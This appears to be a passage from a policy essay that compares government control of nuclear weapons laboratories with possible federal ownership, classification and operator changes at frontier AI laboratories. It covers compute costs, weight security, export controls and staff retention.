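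Full government ownership has also become more expensive. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul. The Atomic Energy Commission did not have to buy Los Alamos in 1947, because the government already owned it.

Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Michael is one of its vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group is considering whether to make companies report incidents in which their AI systems cause harm.

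The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the forecast of gradual control. The government excluded one company from military work, restricted its exports, persuaded several companies to sign voluntary commitments and began to consider mandatory reporting. None of these steps made the government the owner or operator of a leading AI laboratory.

But the forecast is easy to confirm, because almost anything short of a takeover counts as support, even a purchase of shares. Control has also not grown steadily. In January 2025 Trump cancelled an order that had required developers of large models to share safety test results with the government, so Clayton's group is partly considering whether to restore a kind of oversight that the administration gave up. The critics' main point has not been tested in the past two years either, since the president still talks about avoiding regulation that would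 slow American companies. The group's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

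## Whether a classified AI laboratory would follow the nuclear pattern

If the government owned a classified AI laboratory, it could probably replace the operator much as it did at Los Alamos, without giving up ownership or secrecy. Keeping the laboratory's work valuable would be harder, because AI researchers can find work at many other employers, models go out of date quickly, and rivals know much of the same science. No government has publicly tried this with a laboratory that builds leading AI models, so both judgments are inferences from the nuclear cases and from how AI companies work today.

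### Who owns the computers and who pays

The government already owned the site and the plutonium at Los Alamos when it first replaced the operator. A leading AI company owns its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but may rent much of the computing power used to train and run its models. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under terms that extend into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the same filing, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

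Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once full capacity is available, probably in December 2026. One month's payment would be nearly twice what DOE gave Los Alamos for science and engineering in all of fiscal year 2010, before adjusting for inflation. A federal laboratory could do useful secret work for far less by further training a commercial model on classified data. But it would probably need computing on a similar scale to build its own models as good as the leading companies', and Congress would have to keep paying for it.

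Owning the computers would give the government leverage over an operator, since departing managers could not take a data center with them. But that leverage would weaken as the chips aged, so the government would have to keep buying new ones, whereas a plutonium vault can stay useful for decades.

The government is also a minor customer of the AI companies. Los Alamos depends on federal money, but Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The government can still hurt such a company. In February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company listed this order among the events that could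 reduce its revenue. The main danger is probably that other customers might leave a company that is in trouble with the government.

A new federal laboratory would be different because the government could make itself the only customer. So this condition depends less on AI than on how the government sets up the laboratory.

### Stealing weights and stealing plutonium

A plutonium thief has to get a radioactive metal past armed guards, and the theft leaves a gap in the inventory. Model weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The files can take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can copy them easily, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

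Weapon designs are easy to copy too, as Wen Ho Lee showed when he copied the simulation codes at Los Alamos. But a country that steals a design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory to shape it. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to run them, and may be able to rent those.

A laboratory can slow the theft of model weights by limiting all outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave, and someone might notice in that time. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the laboratory would also need searches and a rule that no one may handle the weights alone. The National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets.

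Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have defined five levels of security for AI models. A laboratory at the highest level would have to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign spy agencies, whose operations can involve more than a thousand people. Such an agency might tamper with chips before delivery, recruit a technician and study the building's power use, all at once.

The ease of copying weights supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the government should guard them even more closely than weapon designs, because a single copy gives the thief a finished product that nobody can take back. The other is that secrecy is futile, because one successful theft is enough to defeat it, however many attempts the guards stop.

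The argument that secrecy is futile is stronger for models sold to the public than for those in a classified laboratory. Customers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to be sure that nobody could extract the weights of a model connected to the internet. A classified laboratory could keep its model off the internet, so tight secrecy would at least be worth attempting there.

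Foreign governments may already have some of what a classified AI laboratory would protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues for securing AI research as a national project and reports insiders' claims that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, but many crucial witnesses are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the claims.

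Anthropic warned investors about state-backed hackers, applicants with false identities and employees who give in to outside pressure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many risks that never happen, so the warning is not evidence of a theft. But if Harris and Harris are right, a federal laboratory that started from an existing company's model might be guarding a model that a rival state already had.

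### Whether AI knowledge could be secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act applies to AI where nuclear information is involved. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it worked out the answer from public sources. They cite the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government classified his work.

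Zhang and Henderson think that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be secret from birth. If a company keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. A better general method for training models doesn't concern nuclear physics, so it falls outside the Atomic Energy Act no matter how powerful the resulting model is.

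A federal AI laboratory would not need a new law to keep secrets, because the executive order on classification can cover work done for the government. But Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency now has the authority to classify private research. The Supreme Court expects Congress to give clear permission before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and AI raises such questions. Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act would help, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep people from using them.

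Even with a new law, the government might find it easier to keep a model secret than the ideas behind it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat algorithms that researchers write and discuss as protected speech. They think weights probably lack this protection, because weights are instructions to a machine and people cannot read them as ideas. To stop researchers from publishing their methods, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Publication would seriously weaken secrecy, because a rival that learned the methods could train its own model.

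Regulation could also be too slow. An important new rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and 30 to 60 days of public comment. Those steps can take eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher point out that rules on military matters or emergencies can skip the comment period, and that Congress could exempt an AI agency from some of the steps.

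*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict AI research, and cites the secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. An international body would sort the restricted research into controlled and prohibited kinds. Whether the nuclear rules can constitutionally apply to privately created Restricted Data is unsettled. Similar rules for AI would raise the same question and apply to far more people.

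Export controls have given the government a faster tool. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not easily sort users by nationality.

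The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Commerce often does this for chip sales to China, but it had never used the power so broadly, and these models had not been under export controls before. The department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). During that time, the government decided who could use a private company's product, though it did not own the company and had not classified anything.

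### Staff who have other employers

A warhead designer who leaves Los Alamos can do the same work at essentially one other place in the United States, Livermore. An AI researcher in California can usually join a competitor at once, because the state does not enforce noncompete agreements. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a leading AI company, argues that this mobility would make government coercion self-defeating. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich, so the government could not count on money to keep them.

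Much of what these people know is not written down. According to jhallard, companies have no fixed recipe for a leading model, and researchers often rely on judgment and luck when choosing the settings for a training run. Meta hired individual researchers from rival companies with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it did not reproduce the teams they came from and had not caught up with the leaders by early 2026.

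In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove some of a model's refusals. The staff comply but stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month. The company has to reorganize as a result, investors worry, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

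Each step is plausible, but jhallard chose the steps to see where coercion might lead, and different steps could have ended with most of the staff staying. There is some evidence that AI researchers leave over principles. The founders of Anthropic left senior jobs at OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety. Anthropic also warned investors that it might fail to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, although such warnings are routine.

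Security clearances would shrink the pool further. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, as measured by where they earned their first degree. Background checks can take months or years, and some of these researchers might never pass. In June, Commerce barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models, a small example of nationality rules being imposed on a company that had not hired with them in mind.

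### How quickly an AI secret loses value

An AI model goes out of date much faster than a warhead design. According to jhallard, the leading American companies overtake one another on public rankings within weeks or even days, and their lead over Chinese competitors was about seven months in early 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic's third quarter that year was weak partly because customers disliked three versions of the same model line, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

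Seven months is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights. The comparison is indirect because it is between countries, and jhallard does not explain how to arrive at the figure. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government obtains is no longer among the best within three months, and within a year it may be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. These are also guesses, but they too put the lag in months.

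If a secret laboratory finished a model in January with a seven-month lead, a foreign competitor would have one about as good by August, and soon afterwards anyone might be able to download something similar. A five-year operating contract would cover about eight such periods, so most of the secret weights that a new operator took over at the end of it would no longer be worth protecting. By contrast, when Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, it became responsible for weapon designs that had been worth protecting for decades.

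### Refusals by the company and by the model

Under an M&O contract the government chooses the laboratory's work, so an operator cannot turn down a task the way Anthropic did as a supplier. The Pentagon has tried to make such refusals matter less by buying from several companies. In June it announced that it "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider," Fortune (2026) reported.

AI adds a difficulty that no weapons laboratory has had. In jhallard's scenario, the government gets a contract without the disputed limits, but the model still refuses tasks that look like autonomous killing or domestic surveillance, because training built those refusals into its weights. If the government then replaced the operator, the new company would inherit a model that refuses the same tasks.

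The government could try to train them out, but it would need people who understood the original training, and those people might have left. It would also have to specify what it wanted, which is harder for a model's behavior than for a machine part. Clear authority over the operator would therefore not guarantee control over what the laboratory produced.

### Three laboratories change operators

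Suppose DOE builds an AI laboratory on a federal reservation and hires a company led by a university to run it. Five years later, the department gives the contract to an engineering firm. The firm has to offer jobs to the existing staff, as Triad did, and the guards, computers and clearances stay in place.

The original contract would need a clause stating that the government owns all weights trained at the laboratory. If the laboratory had started from a commercial model, the supplier might still own that model, and its license might not allow a new operator to use it. DOE would need to settle these terms before the first operator began work, while it still had several bidders to choose from.

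The contract could also bind the new operator to the same oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any of a list of dangerous abilities. If the contract required these reports, the new firm would have to provide them from its first day. The main danger would be that the handover prompted researchers to leave. Few people left Los Alamos when its operator changed in 2006, but they had fewer other places to work than AI researchers do.

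A company that the government takes over would be harder to run. Suppose the government buys it, keeps the old managers as its first contractor and replaces them two years later. The government would have to take on the company's computer rental agreements or find others, and decide what to do about the company's customers.

Outsiders could go on imitating the laboratory's model as long as the laboratory kept selling it. If it stopped selling the model, it would lose the income and the user feedback that jhallard considers essential for improving the next one. Foreign staff might lose access on the first day. The government could not make the company's published research secret, and former employees would still know how the company had trained its earlier models.

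The takeover would thus be more disruptive than the later change of operator. By then, most of the people who could not work for the government would already have left, and the rest might accept a new employer calmly. A smooth handover would therefore be poor evidence that the government had kept the staff it wanted when it took over the laboratory.

The third laboratory is a classified unit inside a company that keeps its assets. A few dozen cleared employees work in a guarded building, adapting the company's model to secret military data. If the government moves the work to a competitor after a dispute, it can take back its data and perhaps the adapted weights. The company keeps the original model and the engineers, who return to commercial projects, so the competitor has to start again with its own model. The government would be in much the same position as at Berkeley in 1947.

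The table gives the likely result of each change of operator. All of the entries are inferences.

| Kind of control | New federal laboratory | Company taken over | Unit inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of site and materials | Stays federal, except for licensed models | Stays federal, but rented computers need their own agreements | The company keeps its model, computers and building |
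| Choice of work and budget | The government keeps it | The government keeps it, with pressure from any remaining customers | Ends with the contract |
| Classification | Survives | Survives for new secret work, but earlier knowledge is already outside | Survives for the government's secrets only |
| Access of people | The government still clears staff | The government still clears staff, from a smaller pool | The government loses its say over who works on the company's model |
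| Operating oversight | Continues under the new contract | Continues, if the government has enough experts | Ends, apart from checks on any secrets left behind |

In the first two laboratories, the government could change operators without losing any of the five kinds of control. In the third, it would keep control of its secrets but lose most of the other kinds. How much control the government keeps depends mainly on who owns the weights and computers before the dispute starts, and only a little on whether the work is AI.

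### Whether the control would last

Secrecy tends to last once a government has established it. Staff with clearances must keep secrets after they leave, and agencies that rely on secret work have a reason to protect it from any operator. Officials risk a scandal if they release something dangerous but usually risk nothing by keeping something secret for too long. DOE kept its laser fusion secrets for years while foreign scientists published similar work. An intelligence agency that used an AI model to find weaknesses in foreign networks would have a much better reason for secrecy than DOE had.

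But a secrecy rule can last longer than the advantage it protects, as the fusion rules did. Most AI secrets would also depend on an executive order rather than a statute, and a later president could change that order. A cleared engineer who joined a competitor could keep every promise about secret projects and still use the general skill she had gained from them.

Commercial demand would push the other way, as it did with nuclear fuel and enrichment, and AI has more potential buyers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, presumably almost all of it from customers outside the government. If a federal laboratory had a better model than any on the market, businesses and members of Congress would ask why the public could not use it.

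The government could respond to commercial pressure by releasing a weaker version, or by letting companies sell their own models while it kept the laboratory closed. The lifting of the June export order is weak evidence that such pressure quickly ends restrictions. Commerce may have lifted the order because Anthropic had dealt with the security problem. The order also restricted a product that customers were already using, and a laboratory that has never had customers would be under less pressure.

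A secret model loses value quickly because knowledge spreads fast, but some of the laboratory's other secrets would last longer. Within a year the model might be ordinary, while the list of foreign networks the agency had used it to enter would still be sensitive. A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, as jhallard acknowledges, so the government might find it worthwhile to keep paying for newer secret models as the old ones age.

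Staff departures are the best reason to expect erosion, because the government cannot order people to be inventive. Nevo thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. He told AI Frontiers that most employees would not need direct access to the weights of the best model, so only small groups would have to work in isolation. A contractor could also pay more than the civil service does. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, doubted that top engineers would accept a remote secret site. He expected them to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

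If AI models came to do most of the research, losing a few researchers would matter less, and the computers and weights, which a government can own, would matter more. A stolen copy of the weights would also be more dangerous, because the thief would gain part of the laboratory's research ability. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models already contribute to its research, and thezvi reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the company's business plan.

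### One laboratory and the whole technology

The federal government kept firm control of the Los Alamos site after the Second World War, but the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb within about four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at the laboratory.

Nuclear weapons still spread slowly after that. Mark and Scher count nine countries that have them and no widely reported case of any other group possessing one. They attribute this partly to secrecy, though the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably mattered more. Governments could watch for the large plants that produce these materials even if they could not keep the physics secret.

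Mark and Scher suggest that chips could play the role in AI that fissile material plays in nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a file. It offers less reassurance about American control because Taiwan makes and packages most of these chips, according to Harris and Harris. Private companies also already own huge numbers of chips and use them for ordinary business, while plutonium has almost no ordinary uses.

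Restricting one laboratory would do little to limit the same ability in other laboratories' models. Anthropic said that the weaknesses behind the June export order were minor and common to other companies' models. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, users who lost access to Fable 5 could have found the same weaknesses in a competitor's product.

The federal government could therefore keep all five kinds of control over a secret laboratory through several changes of operator while private companies and foreign governments built models just as capable. To control the technology as well, it would need some power over everyone who could buy or rent enough chips, including people in other countries. It could get part of that power from export rules or a treaty, but none of it from the contract with the laboratory's operator.
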